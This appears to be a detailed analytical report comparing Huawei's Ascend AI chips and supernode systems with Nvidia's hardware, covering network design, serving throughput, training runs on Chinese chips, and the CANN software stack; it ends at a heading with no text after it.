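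*UB-Mesh* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Huawei engineers, analyzes the traffic in training a mixture-of-experts model with 2 trillion parameters. Tensor parallelism produced 53 percent of the traffic, and dividing long texts among chips produced another 44 percent. Tensor parallelism usually stays within groups of 8 to 64 neighboring chips. Data parallelism, which normally spans the whole cluster, produced little more than 1 percent. If most data travel only a short distance, a network with equally fast links everywhere has a lot of expensive capacity that training seldom uses.

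UB-Mesh therefore gives each chip fast direct cables to its neighbors and less bandwidth to chips farther away. If the 64 chips in a rack form a grid of eight rows and eight columns, each chip has a cable to the seven others in its row and the seven others in its column. It needs 14 direct links instead of 63 because it can reach the remaining 49 chips through one intermediate chip. The designers repeat this pattern across rows of racks and then across groups of racks. They estimate that 87 percent of the cables are copper ones about a meter long and only 6 percent are optical.

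Liao and colleagues report that the design uses 98 percent fewer large switches and 93 percent fewer optical modules than a conventional non-blocking network, while training runs at most 7 percent slower. Each rack also has a 65th chip that takes over when one of the others fails. The trade-off is attractive for a country with slow chips and a shortage of parts, but the evidence comes from Huawei and concerns training. Serving a model with wide expert parallelism creates a different traffic pattern from the one the engineers designed for.

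The Atlas 950 also differs from the paper's design. According to Epoch AI, it has 64 chips per rack, 16 racks per pod of 1,024 chips, and eight pods linked by another layer of switches. Xu's plan has 128 computing cabinets and 32 communication cabinets, spread over 1,000 square meters, with optical links between all of them. *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (陶, 2026) describes electrical connections inside each cabinet and optical ones between cabinets. In the paper's design, copper also covers distances of about 10 meters, so a machine with optical links between all its cabinets would save fewer optical modules than the paper estimates.

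### Injection bandwidth and bisection bandwidth

Each chip in the Atlas 950 can send 1 terabyte of data per second and receive the same amount. Xu multiplied the combined 2 terabytes per second by the system's 8,192 chips to get a total of 16 petabytes per second, which he said is 62 times the figure for Nvidia's upcoming rack. The total measures injection bandwidth, the rate at which chips can put data into the network, and bottlenecks within the network may still slow the data.

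Bisection bandwidth is the total capacity of the links between two equal halves of a system's chips, using the division that gives the lowest total. In a non-blocking network, every chip in one half can send at full speed to a chip in the other, so the bisection bandwidth equals the combined injection bandwidth of the chips in one half. A CloudMatrix has 192 chips in each half, each sending 400 gigabytes per second, so its bisection bandwidth is about 77 terabytes per second in each direction. A Blackwell rack has 36 chips in each half, each sending 900 gigabytes per second, for a total of about 32 terabytes per second.

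The same calculation would give 4.1 petabytes per second for a full Atlas 950, but only if the network were non-blocking. If the links leaving each 1,024-chip pod could carry only a quarter of what its chips can send, the bisection bandwidth would be about 1 petabyte per second. Huawei's headline figure would be 16 petabytes per second in both cases.

How much this matters depends on the workload. In the same example, two chips in one pod could exchange data at 1 terabyte per second if nothing else slowed them down. But if every chip sent equal amounts to all the others, seven-eighths of the data would leave the pod, and each chip could send only about 0.29 terabytes per second, less than the 0.4 that the older CloudMatrix can sustain. Programmers would have to place the parts of a model carefully to avoid this slowdown. Nobody outside Huawei can tell how close the example is to the real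 machine, because Huawei publishes neither the bisection bandwidth nor the speed between distant pairs of chips.

### What Huawei announced and what it has shown

Huawei first exhibited a working Atlas 950 in July 2026, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. It had 1,024 chips, an eighth of the maximum. *华为昇腾384超节点商用超750套，950超节点“接棒”* (李, 2026) gives its speed as 1 EFLOPS in FP8, or about 1,000 PFLOPS. *华为昇腾950超节点真机亮相WAIC 2026，1024卡集群部署* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports 16 computing cabinets and also gives the maximum as 8,192 chips. The configuration planned for an October conference in Jinan was the same size, according to *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (ChinaTechNews, 2026).

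The exhibited machine's 1,024 chips in 16 racks make up exactly one pod, by Epoch AI's description. It therefore doesn't show that Huawei can make eight pods work together, which is the hardest part of the design. A 1,000-square-meter computer would be difficult to exhibit, so the smaller machine's size proves little by itself. But *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施* (董 and 白, 2026), a September report from the state news agency Xinhua, also gives 1,024 chips as the maximum for this generation. The 950 systems are in commercial use, but that maximum suggests Huawei is not yet selling the 8,192-chip version.

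In 2025, Xu said that Huawei's full Atlas 950 would have 56.8 times as many chips as Nvidia's Rubin rack and 6.7 times its computing power. Nvidia then called the rack NVL144, after its 144 dies, and now calls it NVL72, after the 72 packages that hold them. Xu counted dies for Nvidia but packages for Huawei, whose chips also have two logic dies each. If packages are counted for both companies, Huawei needs 114 times as many chips to get about 6.5 times the FP8 speed.

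The exhibited version delivers 1,024 PFLOPS at FP8, compared with 1,260 for one Rubin rack. If its chips are 950DTs, it has about seven times the Rubin rack's memory and almost three times the memory bandwidth. With 950PRs, its bandwidth would be only 17 percent higher. The Chinese reports of the exhibition don't specify which chip the system used, and Huawei had scheduled the 950DT for the fourth quarter.

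Huawei's next-generation system was also smaller than planned. In 2025, Xu announced an Atlas 960 with 15,488 chips in 220 cabinets and 30,000 PFLOPS in FP8. The Ascend 960 system that Huawei presented in September 2026 has at most 4,096 chips and about 8,000 PFLOPS. *Представлен гигантский кластер Huawei Ascend 960 SuperPoD* (Jin, 2026) still gives the 2025 plan's figures of 15,488 chips and 220 cabinets for this system, but Xinhua, TechNode and other outlets that covered the event give 4,096 chips.

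Huawei expects to have the 960DT ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, and the 960PR in the third quarter. Huawei may have settled for a smaller domain to get a working system to customers sooner. Epoch AI calls assembling systems with thousands of chips an underappreciated challenge, and notes that Nvidia had manufacturing trouble even with 72 chips in a rack. Customers can join several 960 systems into a larger cluster, but communication between systems may be slower than within one.

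### Near-packaged optics

The main novelty of Huawei's 960 system is near-packaged optics, which convert electrical signals into light within a few centimeters of the chip. In most data centers, plug-in modules at the edge of a switch or server do this conversion, so the signal first has to cross several centimeters of circuit board as electricity. Faster signals weaken more on the way and take more power to restore. Nvidia and Broadcom are working on a related approach, co-packaged optics, which puts the converter in the same package as the chip.

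Huawei says that 5,500 of its new Hi-ONE optical units replace 48,000 conventional modules (林, 2026, *华为昇腾960超节点落地 AI算力竞争从单芯片转向系统工程*). TechNode puts the number at 40,000, but 48,000 fits the other specifications better. Each Hi-ONE unit carries 7.2 terabits per second, nine times the 0.8 of a conventional module, so 5,500 units could replace up to 49,500 modules.

Huawei claims that the change saves more than 550 kilowatts, doubles the time between failures and raises availability to 99.8 percent. The claim is plausible because fewer separate parts should mean fewer failures, and the change addresses a weakness that helped to stop Nvidia's 256-chip machine. But 99.8 percent availability still allows more than 17 hours of downtime a year. It is also little guide to how often a long training run would stop, since one long outage and hundreds of short ones can add up to the same downtime.

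### Nvidia's larger domains

Nvidia is also enlarging its scale-up domains, but more slowly. The Rubin rack still has 72 chips. Nvidia plans domains of 144 and 576 chips for its successor, Rubin Ultra, with copper links inside each rack and optical links between racks. Xu expected the 576-chip system in 2027, but Epoch AI cites recent reports that Rubin Ultra's denser racks have been delayed to 2028. Feynman, the generation after Rubin Ultra, could extend the domain to 1,152 chips in eight racks.

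Nvidia's plans threaten Huawei's lead in total speed, which comes from its larger domains. Even with chips no faster than Rubin, a 576-chip Nvidia domain would reach about 10,000 PFLOPS in FP8, more than Huawei's 4,096-chip system. Huawei would still have about seven times as many chips in one domain, but that helps a customer only if the network and software can keep the chips busy.

### From peak speed to useful speed

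In *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, the industry analyst Peddie (2026) notes that some of Huawei's newest numbers still need to be confirmed by a datasheet. Even a complete datasheet would not include utilization. Huawei's best evidence on utilization so far is a simulation of a 100,000-chip cluster, and no outside party has verified the result. 林 reports that utilization in the simulation was 2.75 times as high with 4,096-chip domains as with eight-chip servers.

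The simulation compares Huawei's system with eight-chip servers. Nvidia's current racks have nine times as many chips in a domain, so the simulation doesn't show how Huawei's system would compare with them. The 2.75-fold gain in utilization is also surprisingly large. Huawei says conventional clusters spend more than 40 percent of training time on communication. If the share were exactly 40 percent, eliminating communication altogether would raise utilization by a factor of only 1.67. A factor of 2.75 is possible only if the eight-chip servers spend at least 64 percent of their time not doing useful work.

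林 gives only the ratio, which fits a rise from 12 to 33 percent as well as one from 18 to 50 percent. If a cluster of B300s ran at 40 percent utilization in FP8, replacing each B300 would take 2.7 Ascend 960s in the first case and 1.8 in the second.

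## Measured speed of Huawei clusters serving models

The most detailed measurements of a Huawei cluster answering users' prompts come from Zuo and colleagues, who work at Huawei and at SiliconFlow, a Chinese AI cloud company. In 2025 they ran DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, on a CloudMatrix 384 using their serving software, CloudMatrix-Infer.

### The CloudMatrix-Infer experiment

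The team used 256 of the machine's 384 chips, 96 for prefill (processing prompts) and 160 for decode (generating answers). The prefill chips were split into six groups of 16, which worked on different prompts. The decode chips formed a single group of 320 dies, with one expert on each die: DeepSeek-R1's 256 ordinary experts, 32 copies of a shared expert that processes every token, and 32 extra copies of ordinary experts to even out the load.

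A third pool used the memory of the servers' CPUs to store the KV caches of earlier prompts. When a new prompt begins with text the system has already processed, the prefill chips can fetch the KV cache for that text instead of recomputing it. With 90 percent of each prompt cached, prefill ran 2.28 times as fast as without a cache. Fetching the caches over the scale-up network gave up to 1.52 times the throughput of fetching them over the machine's slower general-purpose network.

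The team converted the model to INT8 so that the 910C could run it in 8-bit arithmetic. This conversion can worsen a model's answers, but on 16 benchmarks the converted model never scored more than 0.8 points below DeepSeek's official service.

During decode, the model also predicted one extra token at each step and checked it in the next. Zuo and colleagues assumed that 70 percent of these predictions would be correct, which gives an average of 1.7 tokens per step. The actual share depends on the text. At 50 percent, the same chips would generate 12 percent fewer tokens per second.

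### Results per chip

The table compares tokens per second per chip for the 910C, Nvidia's H100 and the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links. The numbers in parentheses are tokens per second per TFLOPS of peak speed (1,000 TFLOPS make one PFLOPS). SGLang is an open-source serving program.

| System | Prefill | Prefill, experts evenly loaded | Decode |
|---|---|---|---|
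| 910C, CloudMatrix-Infer | 5,655 (3.76) | 6,688 (4.45) | 1,943 (1.29) |
| H100, SGLang | 6,288 (3.18) | 7,417 (3.75) | 2,172 (1.10) |
| H800, DeepSeek's live service | 4,026 (2.03) | – | 1,850 (0.93) |
| H800, DeepSeek's test run | – | 7,839 (3.96) | 2,325 (1.17) |

Huawei's system processed 5,655 tokens per second per chip in prefill. The higher figure Huawei advertises, 6,688, is a projection that assumes every expert receives the same number of tokens. In the measured results, a 910C reached about 90 percent of an H100's throughput in both prefill and decode, although its peak 8-bit speed is only 76 percent as high. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100* reports a lower estimate from DeepSeek, which uses the chip but doesn't sell it.

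Decode output per chip falls from 1,943 to 538 tokens per second under the 15-millisecond limit because each chip has to serve fewer users at once. A chip's output is the number of users divided by the time per token. At 49.4 milliseconds per token, each chip served 96 users. Getting below 30 milliseconds required cutting that number to 24, and output fell to 974 tokens per second. Getting below 15 milliseconds required cutting it to 8. An operator who promises to stay under 15 milliseconds therefore needs 3.6 times as many chips to generate the same volume of text as at 49.4 milliseconds.

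Shorter conversations take up less memory, so a chip can serve more users at once. With prompts and answers of 1,024 tokens each, a chip served 128 users and generated 2,733 tokens per second. The same system's output varied fivefold with the test conditions, so a comparison between two systems is of little use unless the conditions match.

The test conditions match fairly well. All the decode tests used 8-bit numbers and conversations of 4,000 to 5,000 tokens, and took about 49 to 56 milliseconds per token. SGLang's H100 result relies on the same 70 percent assumption. But Huawei and SiliconFlow ran only their own system and took the Nvidia results from published posts, so nobody tested both chips in the same way. The two fastest Nvidia results also come from runs with 128 users per chip, compared with 96 on the 910C.

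### What tokens per second per TFLOPS measures

Zuo and colleagues emphasize throughput per TFLOPS, a measure of utilization on which the 910C beats every Nvidia result in the table. DeepSeek-R1 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, which takes about 74 billion operations, so one token per second per TFLOPS corresponds to roughly 7.4 percent of peak speed. By this estimate, the 910C achieved 28 percent utilization in prefill and a little under 10 percent in decode, compared with 24 and 8 percent for the H100. The estimate leaves out some of the work of attention (relating each token to earlier ones).

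High utilization is good evidence that the software and network keep the chips busy, but it doesn't show that the chips are fast, and it doesn't account for price or electricity. A lower peak speed can even improve a chip's score. Memory bandwidth limits decode more than arithmetic does, so if Huawei disabled some of the 910C's arithmetic units, decode might hardly slow down, but throughput per TFLOPS would rise.

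Memory bandwidth is therefore the fairer measure for decode. The 910C generated 607 tokens per second for each terabyte per second of bandwidth, compared with 648 for the H100 and 694 for the H800 in DeepSeek's test run. On this measure, Huawei is 6 to 13 percent behind these two results rather than 10 to 17 percent ahead. Some of the gap probably arises because the 910C served fewer users per chip.

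In tests of individual operations, Huawei's software also used its chip almost as efficiently as DeepSeek's software used Nvidia's H800. For attention, the 910C reached 65 percent of its peak arithmetic speed when arithmetic was the limit and 84 percent of its peak memory bandwidth when memory was the limit. The H800 reached 67 and 90 percent.

### How well the network performs

The CloudMatrix compared better with Nvidia's systems on networking than on chip performance. With 256 participants, sending tokens to their experts took 152 microseconds on the CloudMatrix and 194 on H800s, and collecting the results took 149 and 360 microseconds. A technique that hides this communication behind computation raised the CloudMatrix's decode throughput by only 6 to 9 percent, whereas SGLang reported a 35 percent gain on H100s. Zuo and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the CloudMatrix having less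 waiting time to hide. The H800s used a conventional network between their servers, so the comparison shows an advantage over Nvidia's older systems but doesn't cover its current racks.

*Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025), a second paper from Huawei, reports 2,400 tokens per second per chip at 50 milliseconds, using 144 chips. Sending tokens to experts and collecting the results took about 36 percent of the time. In another test, the engineers used all 384 chips, with attention on some dies and the experts on others, and again got 2,400 tokens per second per chip. Huawei's strategy depends on output per chip holding up as chips are added, and it did not fall here with 2.7 times as many chips, but the two tests divided the model differently, so they are not a clean test of scaling.

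### Comparison with Blackwell

Nvidia's Blackwell chips serve models much faster than the H100. vLLM (2026), an open-source project that develops the serving program of the same name, ran DeepSeek-R1 in FP4 on two GB300s, the version of the B300 in Nvidia's racks. Each chip processed 22,476 prompt tokens per second, four times as many as a 910C. The prompts were half as long as Huawei's, which favors Nvidia somewhat, and the GB300 also benefits from FP4.

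In a test with two prompt tokens for every output token, each GB300 generated 3,072 tokens per second while also processing the prompts. Zuo and colleagues' results imply that a 910C would generate about 1,300 per second on the same mix, since processing two prompt tokens takes 0.35 milliseconds of a chip's time and generating one output token takes 0.42. By this estimate, it takes 2.4 Huawei chips to match one GB300 if the speed of each answer doesn't matter.

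A full rack does better than two chips, especially when users want fast answers. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX* is a public benchmark that tests many chips on the same models. At 45 tokens per second for each user, or one every 22 milliseconds, SemiAnalysis measured 8,703 tokens per second per chip on a GB300 rack running DeepSeek-R1, and 739 on the H100. At 57 tokens per second for each user, the H200, which has more and faster memory than the H100, reached 1,302, compared with 8,552 for the GB300. So the 910C came close to a chip that Nvidia's current racks outperform about twelvefold at 45 tokens per second for each user.

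A GB300 isn't necessarily equivalent to twelve 910Cs, because the CloudMatrix has a faster network than H100 servers do. A 910C generated 974 tokens per second at a similar speed for the user, 24.6 milliseconds per token. But SemiAnalysis counts prompt tokens as well as generated ones and divides by all the chips involved, so a fair comparison must also include Huawei's prefill chips.

With one prompt token per output token, the published results imply that a 910C would process about 1,660 tokens per second, prompt and output combined. One GB300 would match 5.2 of them. With eight prompt tokens per output token, the ratio falls to 2.4 because a 910C spends more of its time on prefill, which it does faster than decoding. The 2.4 figure probably understates the GB300's advantage, because such long prompts would slow both prefill and decoding on the 910C.

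The GB300 is about two and a half to five times as fast as the 910C in serving, though its peak speed in FP4 is nine times the 910C's in INT8. Replacing strong chips with weak ones in serving therefore takes fewer weak chips than their arithmetic speed implies, as the theory of memory-limited decode predicts.

A large scale-up domain can also greatly increase throughput on Nvidia's systems. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* compares similar Blackwell chips in a 72-chip rack and in eight-chip servers. The rack delivered up to 4.4 times as much throughput per chip when each user received 125 tokens per second. With MiniMax M3, a smaller model, SemiAnalysis found that the eight-chip servers beat the racks, partly because the software that distributes requests became the bottleneck.

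### How much serving software matters

On one GB300 rack, changing only the serving program, from vLLM to SGLang, raised output from 1,920 to 9,228 tokens per second per chip. Each user received about 35 tokens per second in this SemiAnalysis measurement, which Epoch AI cites.

This 4.8-fold difference is about as large as the gap between a 910C and a GB300. If four Huawei chips matched one GB300 running SGLang, each Huawei chip would deliver about 2,300 tokens per second, more than a GB300 running vLLM. The choice of program on the Nvidia side could therefore make the Huawei chip look either a quarter as fast as a GB300 or 20 percent faster.

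Results also change quickly after a new model comes out. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports that AMD's MI355X chip became more than 100 times as fast on DeepSeek V4 in 26 days, with no change in hardware. The gain was so large mostly because the first version ran badly, since AMD's engineers had not yet written fast code for many of the model's operations. Nvidia's B200 worked well from the start, so its improvement, by a factor of about 1.7 in six weeks, is a better guide to ordinary tuning.

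Small differences in hardware can also have large effects if they let the software divide the model differently. In SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*, the GB300 reached up to 2.83 times the throughput of the GB200 on DeepSeek-V4-Pro with the same serving program, although it has only 1.5 times the memory and FP4 speed, and the same memory bandwidth. The model's parameters alone take up about 800 gigabytes, and the GB300's extra memory let the software divide the model more efficiently.

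Huawei's 2025 results therefore reflect both the hardware and the software of the time. Zuo and colleagues had access to the engineers who built the machine, so an ordinary customer might not have reached the same speeds. Later software may well have raised those speeds. Spreading work perfectly evenly across the model's experts would by itself raise prefill throughput by 18 percent.

### Tests of the Ascend 950

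Independent speed tests of Huawei's clusters are lacking. Spheron (2026), a GPU rental company, noted in June that Huawei had not submitted the Ascend 950 to MLPerf, a widely used industry benchmark. In September, InferenceX, another benchmark, had pages for Nvidia and AMD chips but none for Huawei's. Testers who can get the hardware can start from the settings SGLang publishes for running DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 8 or 16 cards of Huawei's A3 machines, which use the 910C.

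Shan and colleagues came closest to an outside test of the 950. They analyzed a timing record of the 950DT running DeepSeek-V4-Flash and found that Huawei's software computes and communicates at the same time, and that some operations add no time because they overlap completely with others. This is evidence of careful engineering, but a timing record of one setup can't rank the chip against Nvidia's. In June they promised a comparison with the H200 and B200 on the same benchmark.

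They also praised how Huawei reports speed for models that guess upcoming tokens. Huawei gives the time for each decode step, and customers calculate their speed from the number of tokens per step they get on their own texts. Zuo and colleagues assumed a success rate for the guesses, which this method makes unnecessary.

Speed claims for the 950 are much harder to assess. Architects' Tech Alliance's *How DeepSeek V4 and Huawei Ascend 950 Redefined China’s AI Chip Landscape* says that the 950PR delivers up to 2.87 times the performance of Nvidia's H20, which Nvidia weakened to meet the export rules. That is plausible for prefill, since the 950PR can do far more arithmetic per second, but implausible for decode, because the H20 has 2.5 times the 950PR's memory bandwidth.

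The same article gives 4,700 tokens per second per card at 10 to 20 milliseconds per token, which would mean each card serves 47 to 94 users at once. The 910C served 8 users at 15 milliseconds per token with DeepSeek-R1. But DeepSeek V4 needs much less memory per conversation, so much of the improvement could come from the model rather than the chip.

Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, modeled the performance of Huawei's Ascend 950DT and estimated that one Nvidia GB300 does the serving work of 2.9 to 3.3 of these chips. After allowing for the time real systems lose to failures and uneven demand, and comparing the result with a measured GB300 rack, Cunningham estimated that it takes three to five Ascend chips to match one Nvidia chip.

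Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, reportedly gave a similar ratio at a meeting with investors in July 2026. According to a leaked transcript, he described about 16,000 Huawei chips as equivalent to 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. DeepSeek has served its models on both companies' chips, so Liang has some basis for the estimate, but the transcript includes no test results.

Even at a ratio of four to one, DeepSeek needed more Huawei chips than it had. When it released V4 in April, it warned that throughput would be limited until the second half of the year. The South China Morning Post reported that Huawei's new chips were due then.

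## Models trained on Chinese chips

In January 2024, the Chinese company iFlytek released Spark 3.5, reportedly the first large language model trained entirely on Chinese hardware. A reasoning model, Spark X1, followed a year later. But Blablová and Rahman counted 130 notable Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024, and developers had trained more than 90 percent of them on Western chips. Since then, Huawei has described two large training runs of its own in detail, and a few other groups have published accounts of theirs.

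### The published runs

In *Pangu Ultra* (2025) and *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), Huawei's Pangu team describes training the models of the same names. Pangu Ultra is dense, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token. Pangu Ultra MoE is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 39 billion of its 718 billion parameters per token. The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute's *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) covers the post-training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, meaning further training of the finished model for particular tasks. Feng (2026) reports in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that the institute, Huawei and two partners used at least 1,000 of Huawei's 910C chips for this work.

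| Model | Total parameters | Ascend chips | Utilization before tuning | Utilization after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra | 135 billion | 8,192 | 43% | 52% |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | 718 billion | about 6,000 | 18.9% (on about 4,000 chips) | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (post-training) | 1.6 trillion | at least 1,000 | 11.7% | 34.2% |

The published numbers for Pangu Ultra are enough to estimate the size of the run. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and the model learned from 13.2 trillion tokens, which makes about 1.07 × 10²⁵ operations. The paper puts the total at about 29 percent of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, which fits. If the chips were Ascend 910Bs, with a peak of 0.376 PFLOPS in FP16, the run took about 77 days (6.7 million seconds):

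8,192 chips × 0.376 × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.52 × 6.7 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 1.07 × 10²⁵

Leading American laboratories no longer publish such figures, but a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s running at 40 percent utilization in FP16 would perform about 7 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, or 65 times as many. This comparison is conservative, since Blablová and Rahman wrote in 2025 that frontier training used hundreds of thousands of chips, while every run Huawei had disclosed used several thousand.

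Pangu Ultra's 52 percent utilization is high. In tests by Fernandez and colleagues, Nvidia's H100 reached 41 percent and the older A100 60 percent, though with a much smaller model. The Huawei team reached this level partly by reducing the time chips spent waiting in the pipeline. With eight groups of chips and the batch split into 16 pieces, chips would by formula be idle 30 percent of the time. The team cut this to 6.8 percent by giving each group six separate, smaller sets of layers instead of one large set.

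The run used a conventional cluster of eight-chip servers, not one of Huawei's large scale-up domains, or supernodes. Each chip could send only 25 gigabytes per second to chips in other servers, a sixteenth of what a 910C can send within a CloudMatrix. The run shows that Huawei could train a dense model well on conventional clusters, but it provides little evidence about supernodes. The best evidence for those so far is the post-training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which ran on CloudMatrix hardware.

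### Why mixture-of-experts models are harder

Most leading Chinese models now use a mixture-of-experts design, which Ascend chips initially ran at much lower utilization. To suit the chip, the Pangu team simulated about 10,000 combinations of layer count, width and other dimensions, and chose sizes that divide evenly into the 16-by-16 blocks that Ascend's matrix unit multiplies. The team then raised utilization by 59 percent in four steps. One of the larger gains came from fixing delays in how the servers' CPUs sent work to the accelerators.

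Teams count a model's operations differently, so tokens per second are a safer basis for comparing training runs. Pangu Ultra MoE's cluster processed 1.46 million tokens per second, or about 240 per Ascend chip. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, a similar model with 37 billion active parameters, gives 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens on Nvidia's H800. That is about 1,540 tokens per second per chip, more than six times the Ascend rate.

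If those were 910Bs, which the team used in its simulations, the H800's peak FP16 speed is only 2.6 times as high. Part of the remaining gap is because DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic in FP8, which runs twice as fast on the H800. The models and the lengths of the training texts also differed. A simple estimate of six operations per active parameter puts the Ascend chips at only 15 percent of their peak, half the utilization the Pangu team reports. The estimate leaves out attention, which makes up much of this model's computation, and that omission explains at least part of the difference.

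The 910C has twice the 910B's peak speed, so at the same utilization about three 910Cs would match one H800. The 910C did much better in serving tests by Zuo and colleagues, where it reached about 90 percent of an H100's speed.

*SLAI T-Rex* reports that communication took up 52 percent of the chips' running time before tuning. Nearly half of that went to combining results under tensor and data parallelism, and more than a third to passing data along the pipeline. Traffic between experts, often the main problem on other clusters, took only 15 percent of the communication time. The institute credits the CloudMatrix's fast network, so this part of Huawei's design worked as intended.

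The other large loss came from DeepSeek's sparse attention, which reduces computation by having each token attend to only some earlier tokens. On the 910C, it took about a quarter of the computing time, more than all the matrix multiplications combined. The chip's arithmetic units were mostly idle during these operations because the chip spent the time finding and moving scattered data. A model that needs less arithmetic can therefore still run badly on hardware it wasn't designed for.

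The tuned system is nearly three times as fast as the open-source setup the institute started from. A customer without the expertise to tune the system would need about three times as many chips to match its speed.

Post-training is also a much smaller job than training a model from scratch. The institute used about 10,000 examples for the final stage, after further training on specialized texts. At 34 percent utilization, 1,000 910C chips would take about 16 months to perform as many operations as Pangu Ultra required. The project shows that a CloudMatrix can efficiently update all the parameters of a very large model. It doesn't establish whether tens of thousands of Ascend chips, the number Epoch AI says frontier training needs, can do so for months without constant stoppages.

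Other groups have trained more specialized models. Zhipu, a Beijing AI company, said in January 2026 that it had trained its image generator GLM-Image on Ascend servers from start to finish. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) describes a model for understanding and generating images that its developers trained, tested and served entirely on Ascend. However, 凤凰网's *DeepSeek V4.1 Pro或为2万亿参数* (2026) names three of the largest Chinese language models, each with more than 2 trillion parameters (Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max), and notes that none of their makers has advertised training on Chinese chips. Such a claim would bring a company great prestige in China, so its absence suggests that these companies mostly used Nvidia chips.

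### DeepSeek's failed run

The best-known attempt to train a leading model on Huawei's Ascend chips failed. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use the chips after the success of its R1 model. DeepSeek tried to train the successor, R2, on Ascend but ran into persistent technical problems and could not complete a successful run, even after Huawei sent a team of engineers to its office to help. It returned to Nvidia chips for training and planned to use Ascend for inference, meaning running the finished model. People in the industry told the newspaper that Chinese chips were less stable than Nvidia's and had slower links between chips and weaker software.

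The report relies on unnamed sources and doesn't establish which of these problems stopped the run. It is still valuable, because companies seldom announce failures. A month earlier, Blablová and Rahman noted a rumor on social media that DeepSeek had trained R2 on Ascend 910Bs. Anyone who relied on public claims at the time might have counted R2 as a success.

A list of finished models leaves out the abandoned runs, as well as the restarts and engineers' time behind the successful ones. Huawei could also afford to spend more on Pangu than the model was worth commercially, since a working model helps it sell chips.

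### What ran on Ascend in DeepSeek V4

Shan and colleagues report that DeepSeek has run part of its official V4 service on Huawei's Ascend chips since the model's release in April 2026. DeepSeek has since published the code it uses to run a later model, V4.1 Flash, on Ascend, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

There is no comparable evidence that DeepSeek trained V4 on Ascend. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), says the company validated one technique, which overlaps communication between experts with computation, on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. The technique is useful for serving as well as training, so this doesn't show which chips V4 was trained on. DeepSeek also could not have used Huawei's newest training chip, the 950DT, in quantity, because it was still due by the end of the year when V4 came out, according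 to TrendForce.

Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, writes that DeepSeek plans to make the Ascend 950 its core training hardware for V5, which could extend its work with Huawei from inference to full training. The plan also suggests that DeepSeek did not train V4 this way. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) attributes the news to STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial newspaper that cited several industry sources. If DeepSeek carries out this plan, it will have done what it reportedly failed to do with R2, probably on a larger scale.

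### CANN and CUDA

Developers usually write AI models in a general framework such as PyTorch, which passes each operation to software supplied by the chipmaker. Nvidia's software, CUDA, dates from 2007, and Huawei introduced its equivalent, CANN, in 2019. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes CANN's main parts: a library of ready-made operations, a compiler that arranges them into an efficient sequence, and a library called HCCL that handles communication between chips. Another program, torch_npu, connects PyTorch to CANN.

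Simple PyTorch code needs few changes to run on Ascend. *Intern Lumina U2* used a small program to redirect CUDA calls to Ascend instead of rewriting each call. Kernels, the small programs that carry out particular operations on the chip, were harder to move. Engineers often write kernels by hand for Nvidia's hardware to make a model faster, and these don't run on Ascend. The part of the model that decodes images relied on a popular attention kernel that wasn't available for Ascend, so the team rebuilt it. The team also had to replace the kernel that runs the model's experts.

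Training a model is harder when the chip's software is unreliable, and Blablová and Rahman report that developers often described CANN, Huawei's software for its Ascend chips, as unstable, poorly documented and prone to crashes. Huawei sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help them move their training code from CUDA and keep it running, but hundreds of smaller customers can't get that kind of help. The Ascend version of vLLM, which is used to serve models, is a separate project that replaces large parts of the original. It supports only some of the features available on CUDA, and which ones it supports depends on the version.

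Huawei began to open-source CANN in August 2025, so outside developers can now investigate failures and adapt the code themselves. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) reports that in September 2026 DeepSeek released Ascend support for several of its own libraries and for TileLang, a separate open-source language for writing kernels at a higher level. If developers can write a kernel once and have TileLang produce efficient versions for both Nvidia and Huawei chips, porting will take much less work. But DeepSeek keeps separate Ascend versions of its libraries for matrix multiplication and communication between experts, so developers still have to do a good deal of the work twice.

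The Ascend 950 can also be programmed more like an Nvidia chip. In Nvidia's style, called SIMT, a programmer writes instructions for a single thread, and the chip runs thousands of threads at once, each of which can fetch data from a different place. Earlier Ascend chips use SIMD, in which one instruction processes a whole block of numbers that the programmer has to gather first. The 950 supports both. SIMT should be most useful for irregular operations such as sparse attention, which slowed the 910C badly. The 950 also has a separate communication engine, so exchanging data takes less time away from computing. Both changes address losses that *SLAI T-Rex* measured, but no published training run shows how much they help. Engineers still have to tune CUDA programs for the 950's memory and matrix units to make them run fast.

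### The 60 percent figure

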